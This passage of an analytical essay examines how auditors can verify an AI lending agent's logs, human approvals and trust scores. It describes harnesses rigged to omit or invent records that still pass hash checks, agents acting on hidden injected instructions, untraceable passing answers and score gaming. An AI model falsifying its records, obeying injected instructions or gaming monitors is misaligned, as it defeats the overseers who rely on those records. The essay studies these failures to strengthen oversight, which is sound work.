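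A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual review with that classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The results also come from coding, and loan officers may be more careful. Still, a bank that relies on its officers' approvals should find out how often they catch a bad loan.

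Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans, and their pay depended on how the chosen applicants had performed or repaid. Some received advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and its advice shifted their choices against women and Italians.

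These professionals often overrode the AI, partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred. So if the bank's log shows that officers reject 20% of the agent's recommendations, the auditor still has to check whether those rejections were right.

Signs of attention in the log, such as how long an officer kept a file open, don't reliably show effective oversight. In the interviews behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), no single behaviour consistently indicated it, and people described staying active and approving actions without reasoning about the content. The officer also needs a source of information other than the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human involvement only helps if the person "can independently see into the loop". If the agent misreads a payslip and the officer sees only the agent's summary, careful reading won't reveal the mistake.

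A better method is to test the reviewers directly, as an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed for human oversight under the AI Act. The bank could add applications with known errors to the officers' normal queue, make sure that none leads to a real loan, and measure what share the officers catch. This would still not prove that an officer exercised judgement on any particular loan.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a logged human approval or rejection as exactly the oversight the Act envisions. That reading seems too generous. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that Article 12's logging duty is separate from Article 14, and that Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority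 and support. A log of approvals and rejections contains little evidence that an overseer has any of these.

### What system logs miss about delegation

The approval problem is part of a wider argument about Article 12. In 2026, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argued that ordinary system logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. These logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody exercises.

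Suppose the loan agent can't work out whether an applicant can afford a loan, so it passes the file to an officer with the note "ready for approval". The officer assumes the agent has checked affordability, and so approves the loan. The log correctly records the handover, the note and the approval. But nobody assessed affordability, and no field in the log shows that each side was relying on the other.

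The paper proposes a minimum set of extra records, including transfers of authority, the system's intended and actual roles, points at which a person exercised oversight, attempts to correct misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. It illustrates these with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Two illustrations are too few to show how many failures the extra records would catch in practice.

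The practical point is convincing, but the legal one is less certain. Article 12 doesn't list these events, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a stronger basis in Article 14, because a log can satisfy the recording duty and still not support a finding that effective oversight was possible. Extra fields also have limits. If the officer ticks a box marked "affordability checked", the auditor must still work out whether the officer checked it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that richer logs can expose private data and be used to monitor workers, so a company shouldn't record everything.

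### What configuration evidence can prove

Configuration evidence can rule out whole classes of action, which a sample of past decisions cannot do. Suppose the agent has its own account in the bank's loan system, and the system rejects any loan above 25,000 euros from that account. Then the agent can't book a 40,000-euro loan through that account, even if an applicant hides instructions in a payslip and the model follows them. Tallam describes such authority as "bounded by construction". If an auditor instead reads 500 of 20,000 files and finds no oversized loan, there could still be one among the rest.

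This only works if something outside the model enforces the limit. An instruction never to lend more than 25,000 euros is part of the configuration, but the model may not follow it. The auditor also has to check that the agent has no other route to the loan system, that the limit stayed in force all quarter, and that the software applying it works. These checks are usually much easier than judging thousands of lending decisions, and they can run quickly when automated. CatchBench's test checks all 1,187 configurations in about a second, although its results show that deciding which permissions are unnecessary is harder than listing them.

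Two members of a European Commission forum discussed how much weight to put on permissions. In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) argued that companies need evidence of oversight for each action an agent takes, and promoted his own tool for producing it. His example was an agent that has permission to read, export and delete data, where each action looks harmless but the sequence could be a theft. Remy Wehrung replied that the more fundamental question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara answered that outsiders can't test the company's justification for granting them without seeing what the agent did.

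Wehrung's point is the stronger one for permissions the agent doesn't need. If the loan agent never needs to export customer files, removing that permission is better protection than logging every export. But the agent needs permission to approve loans, and it used that permission for the unchecked Saturday loans, the customer who borrowed twice and the hotel worker. For those cases, the auditor needs to know what the agent did.

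## Whether a log is complete and true

To find out what the loan agent did, an auditor will start with the bank's log. Step 1 of the bank's argument says that the log holds every relevant action as it happened. That sentence combines three claims:

- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them.
- *Completeness*: every relevant event has an entry.
- *Truth*: each entry was correct when the harness wrote it.

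Companies mostly offer evidence of a log's integrity, because standard tools exist for it. A log advertised as "tamper-proof" is usually one that uses those tools.

### How a log can reveal tampering

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for one system that controls AI agents:

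hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose entry 500 records the approval of an 18,000-euro loan, and an employee later changes the amount to 8,000. When the auditor recomputes the hash of entry 500, it no longer matches the stored one. The employee could replace the stored hash too, but the hash of entry 501 depends on the old hash, so entry 501 would then fail the same check.

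An employee who can rewrite the whole log can defeat the hash chain by recomputing every later hash. Digital signatures make that harder, because signing requires a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the bank holds the secret key, it can still sign a rewritten log. To make such a rewrite detectable, the bank can create outside checkpoints by regularly sending its newest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a public time-stamping service. If the bank later rewrites an entry that a checkpoint covers, its chain will no longer lead to the hash that the outsider holds.

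Checkpoints also help reveal deletions at the end of a log. If someone removes the last ten entries, every link in the remaining chain is still correct. Tallam deleted one record at a random position in each of 2,000 trials. The hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed those at the end. With regular checkpoints of the newest hash, it revealed all of them. Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be deleted without detection, and Shaw's exported logs sometimes had several hundred of these.

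All these tools protect only the entries that exist. If the harness never writes an entry for a loan, there is nothing to hash or sign, and the log passes every check. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a four-step scale (no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed), but even a log with the top grade can be missing events.

### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao takes the email example from earlier through five states of evidence, and the verdicts show how much depends on who wrote each record.

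The claim is that the company's agent followed company policy whenever it emailed an attachment to an outside address in March. Before such an email goes out, the policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the company.

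| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| B | One email for which the agent's log, the grant and the delivery record all match | This email complied |
| C | An email that the gateway delivered, with a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface but no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
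| D | An email with no grant named in the agent's log, and a grant log that lost the relevant hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed, hash-chained agent log that passes every check and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

Zhao argues that an auditor shouldn't report a violation in state D just because no surviving record contains a grant, since the grant may have been recorded in the hour that was lost. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

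State E matters most for step 1. The agent's log passes every technical test of integrity but is missing an email sent from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the email by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which from these records, but without the gateway's log wouldn't have known that an email was missing.

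### Identical records, different histories

Zhao turns this into a short proof. The bank's quarter could have gone two ways. In the first, the agent approved only the loans in the log, and all of them complied with policy. In the second, it also approved a loan for someone with no verified income, and the harness wrote no entry for it. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable" as the only verdict that is never wrong.

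To tell whether a loan is missing from the log, an auditor needs a record that would be different if that loan existed. Hashes, signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they would be the same either way.

Supporting a claim about every action takes evidence about every action, including any that the harness didn't log. One authenticated violation can refute the claim, even if half the log is missing. But if the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant or an income check, the auditor must know that the record that should contain it is complete, so the verdict in state C depends on a complete grant log.

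Zhao's proof relies on a simplified model in which the company and its agent may leave actions out of their records but never invent them, and independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. Real systems can violate both assumptions. Inventing an income check would help a dishonest bank at least as much as omitting a loan from its records, because it would make a bad approval look compliant.

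### When the harness writes a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider's harness write a false record in 28 runs. In 14 of them, the harness left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a statement the model had never made, that all the software tests had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification, because the harness hashed each false record just as it would have hashed a true one.

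They also examined sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, whose source code is public. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. An AI model scored the frameworks and had to cite the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no checkable record in any framework. The frameworks banks buy may be better, but a bank should have to show that the one it uses is.

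An auditor might still hope to spot a false record by reading it carefully. To test this, the researchers took 115 records of coding tasks and made one careful change to a copy of each, by removing, rewriting or inventing something. They then asked AI models and a human panel whether each record had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
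| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Claude was more useful but still missed half of the alterations. Yet the same models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. So an auditor, or an AI model helping one, could read a log and explain convincingly what went wrong without noticing that part of the log was false.

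Claude and DeepSeek couldn't tell when a harness had left out a reply. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude answered no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and for 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and for 11 of 14 faithful ones. Newer models may be better at noticing clumsy edits. But if a record with a missing reply looks just like a complete one, no reader, however capable, can find the gap, for the reason given in Zhao's proof.

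### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then added an independent record, using software that the harness didn't control. Any harness has to communicate with the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded events at those two points. One part of the software logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed.

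A simple program then compared the two records without checking whether entries sounded plausible. It counted anything found only in the independent record as an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite.

The main test consisted of 84 runs with GPT-5.5 across three coding harnesses, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. When the researchers compared clean records with the independent record of a different task, the program flagged all 199, so the lack of false alarms wasn't simply due to lenient rules.

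In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it allowed only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from harmless quirks, such as a final tool result that the harness saved but never sent to the model. An auditor who tries this on a new log format will probably need time to learn its quirks before trusting the alarms.

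The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model to send a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained a setting it didn't recognise. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent through SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs, though the records of those runs all looked complete.

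Because SWE-agent rejected those replies, the missing entries were mostly attempts rather than completed actions. They could still matter a great deal in lending. Suppose the loan agent's model sends three calls at once, one of which would approve a loan with no income figure, and the harness rejects the reply without logging it. The bank makes no bad loan, but it gets no warning that its agent attempted a call that breaks the rules. Such gaps were uncommon. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

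Where the independent record is made also matters. In one experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the harness's record received it. The log of messages to the model therefore contained the same false pass. The log of running programs held the failure code that the test program had returned, and it showed the failure in all 11 runs in which the test failed. Similarly, a loan agent's harness could give the model a false credit score. The messages to the model would all agree with the bank's log, and only the credit bureau's own record would differ.

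A company that runs both the harness and the independent record could falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore compared their record with copies stored by the model's developer. The two matched exactly for all 708 model calls in the main test. When they later extended the test to two more harnesses, the developer returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so a bank can't count on always having such copies.

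These were coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, and a bank's systems are more complicated, but the principle should still apply. The extra logging typically delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

### Refusing to act without a record

An independent record reveals a gap in the log afterwards. A company can also try to prevent gaps by making its agent wait to act until the log entry is safely stored. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when a control isn't working, and fail-open if it continues.

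Shaw tested a fail-closed design in a system called Oathpost, which decides whether an agent's tool calls may run:

1. The agent's software asks the decision service whether a call may go ahead.
2. The service checks the call against the policy.
3. It adds its decision to a hash chain and waits for the database to confirm that the entry is on disk.
4. Only then does it send its answer.

If anything goes wrong before the last step, the service returns an error instead of a decision, and the agent's software doesn't make the call.

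Shaw tested this under stress by crashing, freezing and slowing down parts of the system, cutting network connections and filling up storage. The 70 runs covered 13 kinds of fault and included some runs without a fault. A separate checker compared the answers that the agent's side had received with the entries in the chain. Each of the 125,112 decisions the service returned was in the chain exactly once.

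For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before writing them to disk, then crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that the agent's side had already received disappeared from the log. The hash chains still verified in all five runs because only the newest entries were lost. For a bank, this could mean that an approved loan leaves no trace in a log that still passes its integrity checks, even though no one acted dishonestly.

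The fail-closed log lists decisions, some of which never led to an action. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests had an entry in the chain although the answer never arrived, and another 4,548 answers came after the two-second limit, when the agent's software would have stopped waiting. The log might therefore contain an approval for a loan that the bank never made, so an auditor has to check the loan system to find out whether the loan exists.

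Waiting for the record also slows each decision. At low load, writing the entry took 13 of the 29 milliseconds the service spent on each decision. One customer's agents could make about 58 decisions per second before delays became noticeable. With an extra 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between the service and its database, that fell to about one per second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and built both the system and the checker, so these figures are only a rough guide to what another company would see.

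The speed limit would hardly affect the loan agent. If each of its 20,000 applications took 20 tool calls, it would make 400,000 calls in the quarter, or about one every 20 seconds. The bigger drawback is that lending stops whenever the log is unavailable. That is probably worthwhile for personal loans, since an applicant can wait an hour. But if an agent that blocks fraudulent card payments refuses to act, it could let the fraud through, so failing closed isn't always safer.

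An auditor also has to check which setting the company uses. Oathpost fails open by default, which means it lets the call run and saves a marker that the call ran without a decision. Other systems may lose records without leaving a marker. Shaw notes that the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a common policy engine, drops its oldest events when its buffer is full.

### Checking the loan agent's log

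Independent records can have gaps too. A gateway logs only what passes through it, and a fail-closed service can record only the calls it receives. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls check, found that most deployed systems use the designs with the narrowest coverage.

One way to reduce the problem is to close the routes that bypass the log. The main test in *Hearsay* confined each harness to a network whose only exit was through the logging software, and no connection that bypassed it succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A bank could similarly set up its loan system to accept the agent's bookings only through one gateway. To prove that no other route exists, the auditor needs the bank's configuration settings as well as its records.

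The other way is to put the independent record as close as possible to the harm. An agent might find several ways to approve a loan, but the borrower gets the money only if the bank's payment system sends it. A list of payouts from that system therefore includes every loan that was paid out, however the agent approved it.

Suppose the agent's log shows 11,600 approved loans and the payment system shows 11,603 payouts linked to the agent's account. The auditor has three loans to investigate. As in the email case, a member of staff may have used the agent's account, which is a good reason to give the agent an account that nobody else can use. The auditor should also look for approvals in the log that have no payout. Such an entry could be invented, or the customer could have changed their mind.

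Refused applicants don't appear in the payment system, so the auditor needs a different record for them, which could come from the website or branch system that receives applications. If that system received 20,000 applications, the log should contain 20,000 outcomes, each an approval, a refusal or a handover to a loan officer. If it contains only 19,950, the log doesn't show what happened to 50 of the applications.

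Matching records don't prove that the agent decided well. If it misread a payslip and entered an income of 3,800 euros instead of 3,300, the log and the loan system will both show 3,800. The log is true in the sense that it correctly records what the agent did, but the applicant's income is wrong.

In the example, the bank has offered only the log that its own harness wrote, so step 1 cannot be decided. This also weakens the replay result, because the audit firm drew its 500 decisions from that log and could not have picked any decision missing from it.

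### Privacy and retention

Another objection to fuller logs is that they create more copies of people's private information. A loan agent handles payslips, credit reports and bank statements, and every extra record of its work is another place they could leak from. The copies stored by the model developer strengthened the results in *Hearsay*, but such copies would be awkward for a bank because they would contain its applicants' documents.

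The best answer is to keep the second record small. Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields the decision rule uses, and that the company limit who can see it and how long it is kept. An auditor checking the log for missing loans needs the application number, amount, time and account from the payment system, but not the payslip.

If the bank deletes old entries to comply with data protection law, an auditor can no longer recompute the hash chain through them. Tallam writes that the bank can either keep enough of the old hashes to prove that the remaining entries are still in place, or accept that nobody can check entries from before a certain date.

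A bank can avoid part of the problem by keeping personal documents out of the chain. The log entry would contain only a hash of the payslip, which would be stored separately, so the bank could delete the payslip and still verify the chain. For short items such as a salary, the bank should mix in a secret random value before hashing, or someone could try every likely salary until one matched. Once the payslip is gone, nobody can check whether the agent read it correctly, so the bank should measure the agent's accuracy before it deletes the documents.

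## What a change in a logged score shows

The bank's log records the agent's trust score as well as its actions. The bank draws two premises from the score's history: the score falls when the danger of harm rises (step 3), and it stayed above its limit of 60 all quarter (step 4). If the log is complete and accurate, an auditor can check step 4 by looking up the lowest score that quarter. But staying above 60 only matters if step 3 is true, which depends on how the bank calculates the score.

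### How trust scores are built

Some scores combine what an agent could do with what it has tried to do. *KYA* (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for riskier agents. The static part of the score comes from the agent's setup. Every agent starts with 5 points and gets 4 more for each tool that can change something, 30 more if no person oversees it, and up to 60 more for the sensitivity of the data it handles. Some combinations of features then multiply the total, for example by 1.5 if an agent can run code and accepts input from users.

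While the agent runs, KYA adds up to 50 points for what it tried to do, by default over the past 24 hours. It counts events such as blocked actions, data leaks and attempts to use a tool outside the agent's list:

runtime points = min(50, Σ wₛ × log₂(1 + cₛ))

Here cₛ is the number of events of type s, and wₛ is the weight of that type. One event adds wₛ points, three add 2wₛ and seven add 3wₛ. Quadri chose the logarithm so that several kinds of misbehaviour would count for more than one kind repeated, but it also makes large increases look small. If an agent's blocked actions rise from 31 to 63 in a day, its score rises by wₛ, the same amount as for the first blocked action.

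KYA keeps a separate trust counter, which starts at 50, loses points for each bad event and recovers over time. It loses 2 points for a blocked action and 10 for a data leak. An agent counts as "neutral" down to 40 points and "risky" below that. So a new agent still counts as neutral after one leak of customer data, but counts as risky after six blocked actions, which may have harmed nobody. Quadri acknowledges that the weights come from expert judgement, published guidance and attack tests, and that nobody has calibrated them on real incidents.

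The paper's main example is a group of loan agents at a bank. One agent scores 77 in two passages, although one passage gives it no human oversight (worth 30 points) and the other gives it partial oversight (worth 10). An auditor would want to recompute that score from the published weights.

Other scores are weighted averages. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, score the record of a finished task on ten components, each from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour. The total is the sum of each component multiplied by its weight:

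| Weight of each | Components |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Instruction integrity, tool correctness |
| 0.10 | Planning, tool selection, tool invocation, alignment |
| 0.08 | Memory, tool faithfulness, security |
| 0.06 | Execution integrity |

Suppose the loan agent scores 95 on everything, and then its document reader starts misreading payslips. Tool correctness, which measures whether tools return the right output, falls from 95 to 40. The total falls by 0.15 × (95 − 40) = 8.25 points, to 86.75. Even if tool correctness fell to zero, the total would still be 80.75, far above the bank's limit of 60.

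Nag and colleagues recognised that an average can hide a severe failure, so they added a cap. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, the total cannot exceed 30. The two heaviest components don't trigger the cap, so it wouldn't help with the payslips. The cap also makes the total change abruptly. If security fell from 95 to 30, the total would drop by 5.2 points, to 89.8. If security then fell another 0.1 points, the total would drop to 30.

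The published results also give a reason for caution, because in one test the score and the label ranked two agents' safety in opposite order. The test used an email containing hidden instructions from an attacker. GPT-5 scored 30, and AgentAudit labelled its behaviour "safe by incompetence". Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 but was labelled "unsafe compliance", which means the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. Each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own.

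### Validity, calibration and drift

A score is valid for a purpose if it measures what people use it to measure. The bank treats its score as a measure of danger, so it needs evidence that harmful actions are more common when the score is low.

Calibration matters when people read a score as a probability. If a calibrated score gives each of 100 applications a 5% chance of harm, about five should turn out to be harmful. A score can rank cases well without being calibrated. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a score for whether a document is good enough evidence to let an agent act. On synthetic test data, acceptable documents outscored unacceptable ones in 98.4% of random pairs. As probabilities, though, the scores were off by about 23 percentage points on average. The paper therefore describes the score as a number to compare with a threshold, not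 a probability. Similarly, a trust score of 94 at the bank doesn't mean a 6% chance of harm.

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the cases it receives. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that drift in a deployed system can come from its prompts, model, retrieved documents, tools, user feedback or refusal policy. Because of drift, a score that was valid in January may not be valid in June.

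### What can move a score

When the score falls, the bank's agent may not have changed at all. There are at least five possible causes, and an auditor needs different records to tell them apart:

| What changed | Loan example | Records that help identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The developer updates the model, or the bank edits the instructions | Dated versions of both, and results from running the same test applications through each |
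| Its users | More seasonal workers apply, or applicants start hiding instructions in payslips | Application data, and scores for similar applicants before and after |
| The tools | The credit bureau changes the format of its reports | The tools' raw outputs and error logs |
| The scorer | The bank replaces the model that judges each file | The scorer's version and prompt, and its marks on a fixed set of old files |
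| The weights | The bank halves the penalty for a failed tool call | Dated copies of the formula, and old component scores put through the new one |

The bank can make these comparisons only if it logs every component of the score as well as the total. Keeping the full record of each task also helps. Nag and colleagues designed AgentAudit to apply new scoring methods to old records without running the agent again.

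Automatic checks of the setup catch only some of these causes. KYA hashes 18 fields of an agent's definition, including its instructions, tools and model, so it detects any edit to those fields. Quadri notes that it misses a model that behaves differently under the same name, a tool that returns different data and a change in the documents an agent consults.

The scorer is often a language model itself, and replacing it can change the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when a new version of Mistral Small replaced the previous one as a judge of research proposals, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. If a bank made a similar switch, its trust score might become almost flat, which is easy to mistake for stable behaviour.

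*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) found that agents' median score was 7.76 with the smallest judge model and 6.27 with the largest, although the judges didn't score fully matched sets of agents. A score is easier to audit when it is built from checks that don't depend on a judge's opinion, such as whether a tool call that the agent claims to have made appears in the record. For scores that do depend on a judge, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) recommends keeping an audit trail of the judging procedure. It also found that asking a judge repeatedly adds little when the judge's errors are correlated.

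To find out whether the judge has changed, a company can use an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs that people have already scored. The current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals. The outputs and the human scores never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. Yitao Li tested this method in *Who Drifted* (2026) with a real change of judge version. It detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.

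A stable judge can still be wrong. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) kept the judges fixed and changed the agents. On coding tasks of equal difficulty, the judges accepted more of the failed solutions when a more capable agent had written them. An anchor set can't reveal this problem because it contains only old outputs. A bank that upgrades its agent should therefore have people mark a sample of the new agent's files too.

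Scores also move by chance. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 50 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. Recorded passes tended to be an agent's better runs, so some decline after a good result is expected.

### Detecting a change step by step

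When a score changes constantly, reviewers need a rule for deciding which changes matter. Yitao Li found that running a standard statistical test every time a new result arrived gave false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to be wrong.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that adds up small pieces of evidence until they reach a threshold. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form:

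S₀ = 0

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

Zᵢ is the evidence from observation i. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. A positive value points to a change. The alarm goes off when Sᵢ reaches a chosen threshold, h.

For simple counts, Zᵢ can be rescaled to the count minus a fixed allowance. The bank could use the method like this:

1. From a normal period, the bank works out that its detector flags about 11 of every 1,000 applications.
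2. It wants to catch a rise to about 16, so it sets the allowance in between, at 13.
3. After each batch of 1,000 applications, it adds the number of flags to a running total and subtracts 13. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero.
4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 12.

| Batch | Flags | Flags minus 13 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
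| 3 | 14 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | +5 | 9 |
| 7 | 16 | +3 | 12 (alarm) |

Three high batches in a row trigger the alarm, although none is extraordinary on its own. The method also estimates when the change began. As *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) explains, the usual estimate is the last reset, so the change probably began just after batch 4. With a higher threshold, the bank would get fewer false alarms but would detect real changes later.

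The bank should apply CUSUM to the raw flags rather than to its trust score, because the score recovers after a run of clean actions, which erases some of the evidence CUSUM would accumulate.

CUSUM also needs a reliable description of normal behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical versions often assume that normal behaviour is known or has a simple mathematical form, which is unrealistic for free text. An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change either. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which uses CUSUM to monitor agents, cites earlier work in which methods for tracing failures afterwards named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

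### What the 216 falls contain

The loan agent's score fell 216 times in the quarter. Assume that a detector reviews every application and that the score falls whenever it flags one. Assume also that 20 of the 20,000 applications involved a harmful action, and that the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The expected results, rounded, are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
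|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 200 | 19,780 | 19,980 |
| Total | 216 | 19,784 | 20,000 |

Only 16 of the 216 falls in the score, about 7%, involve real harm. The share is this low because harmless applications are so common that they produce most of the flags, even though the detector is 80 times as likely to flag a harmful application as a harmless one. The other four harmful actions do not change the score.

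The flags are a good way to choose files for review. By reading 216 files, an auditor would find 16 of the 20 harmful actions, while 216 files picked at random would probably contain none. The number of falls is much less useful as a measure of danger. If H is the number of harmful applications, then:

expected falls = 0.80 × H + 0.01 × (20,000 − H) = 200 + 0.79 × H

With no harmful actions, the bank would expect 200 falls, and chance would typically shift that by about 14 either way, so a total of 216 would not be unusual in a quarter without any harm. If harmful actions doubled from 20 to 40, the bank would see only about 16 more falls. It would see 20 more if the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because more applicants sent blurry photos of their payslips.

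The score can improve while more harmful actions go unnoticed. Suppose the bank upgrades its agent and the remaining mistakes become harder to spot, as in Jiapeng Li's coding tasks. If the detector now catches only 60% of harmful actions, it correctly flags 12 of the same 20. The total drops from 216 to 212, but the number of harmful actions that nobody notices doubles from four to eight.

Step 4 has a further weakness. Suppose each flag lowers the score by 3 points and every 20 clean applications raise it by 1. The flags come about 93 applications apart on average, so the score has usually recovered before the next one. It would take at least 14 flags in quick succession to bring the score from 100 to below 60. The limit might stop an agent that suddenly fails on many files in a row, but 16 harmful actions spread over three months would not bring the score down that far. The bank's score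 could stay above 60 all quarter while the agent harmed 20 applicants.

### Why logged changes are still worth having

A log of score changes can still be useful evidence, first of all about whether anyone was monitoring the agent. A score that stays at 100 for three months could come from a perfect agent or from a detector that stopped working on the first day. With 216 falls spread across the quarter, the second explanation is very unlikely. At the usual rate, the chance of no falls in a given stretch of 1,000 applications is about 1 in 50,000, so an auditor who found such a gap should ask whether the detector was running. The bank could provide stronger evidence by regularly giving the detector test files known to be bad and logging whether it flagged them.

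The log can also show when behaviour changed, which a quarterly average would hide. If flags rise from 11 to 17 per 1,000 applications within hours of a model update, the auditor has good reason to suspect the update. The bank can then run the same test applications through both versions to check.

Perhaps most usefully, an auditor can check whether anyone responded. Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review, recalibration, a switch to a fallback and suspension of a feature. For each alarm, the auditor can look for a record of who investigated, when they started, what they found and what they changed. If the bank ignored its alarms for six weeks, the control failed. In the example, the score never reached its limit, so there are no formal reviews to examine, and the auditor would have to ask what staff did about the individual flags.

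A change in a logged score can be informative even if the score is not a calibrated measure of danger, as long as the detector responds to something relevant and the log is complete enough to show when it did.

### When the score becomes a target

A common objection is that people and systems learn to improve a score without improving what it stands for. If managers reward a team for a high trust score, the team could loosen the detector or reduce the penalties. It could also tell the agent to hand every difficult file to a loan officer, which would raise the agent's score but move the risk elsewhere. Automated training can have the same effect. Jiapeng Li cites research in which training a model against a fixed reward score eventually worsened its true performance while the score kept rising.

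Agent tests show that a score based on final answers can give full credit for work that nobody can trace. Sediqin and colleagues looked for passing answers that no recorded computation or input could explain. They found one among 22 passes for Claude Opus 5 and ten among 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They checked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs by hand, including those that hadn't passed, and confirmed every verdict. The finding doesn't prove that the agent intended to cheat, and nobody had trained these agents to raise a trust score.

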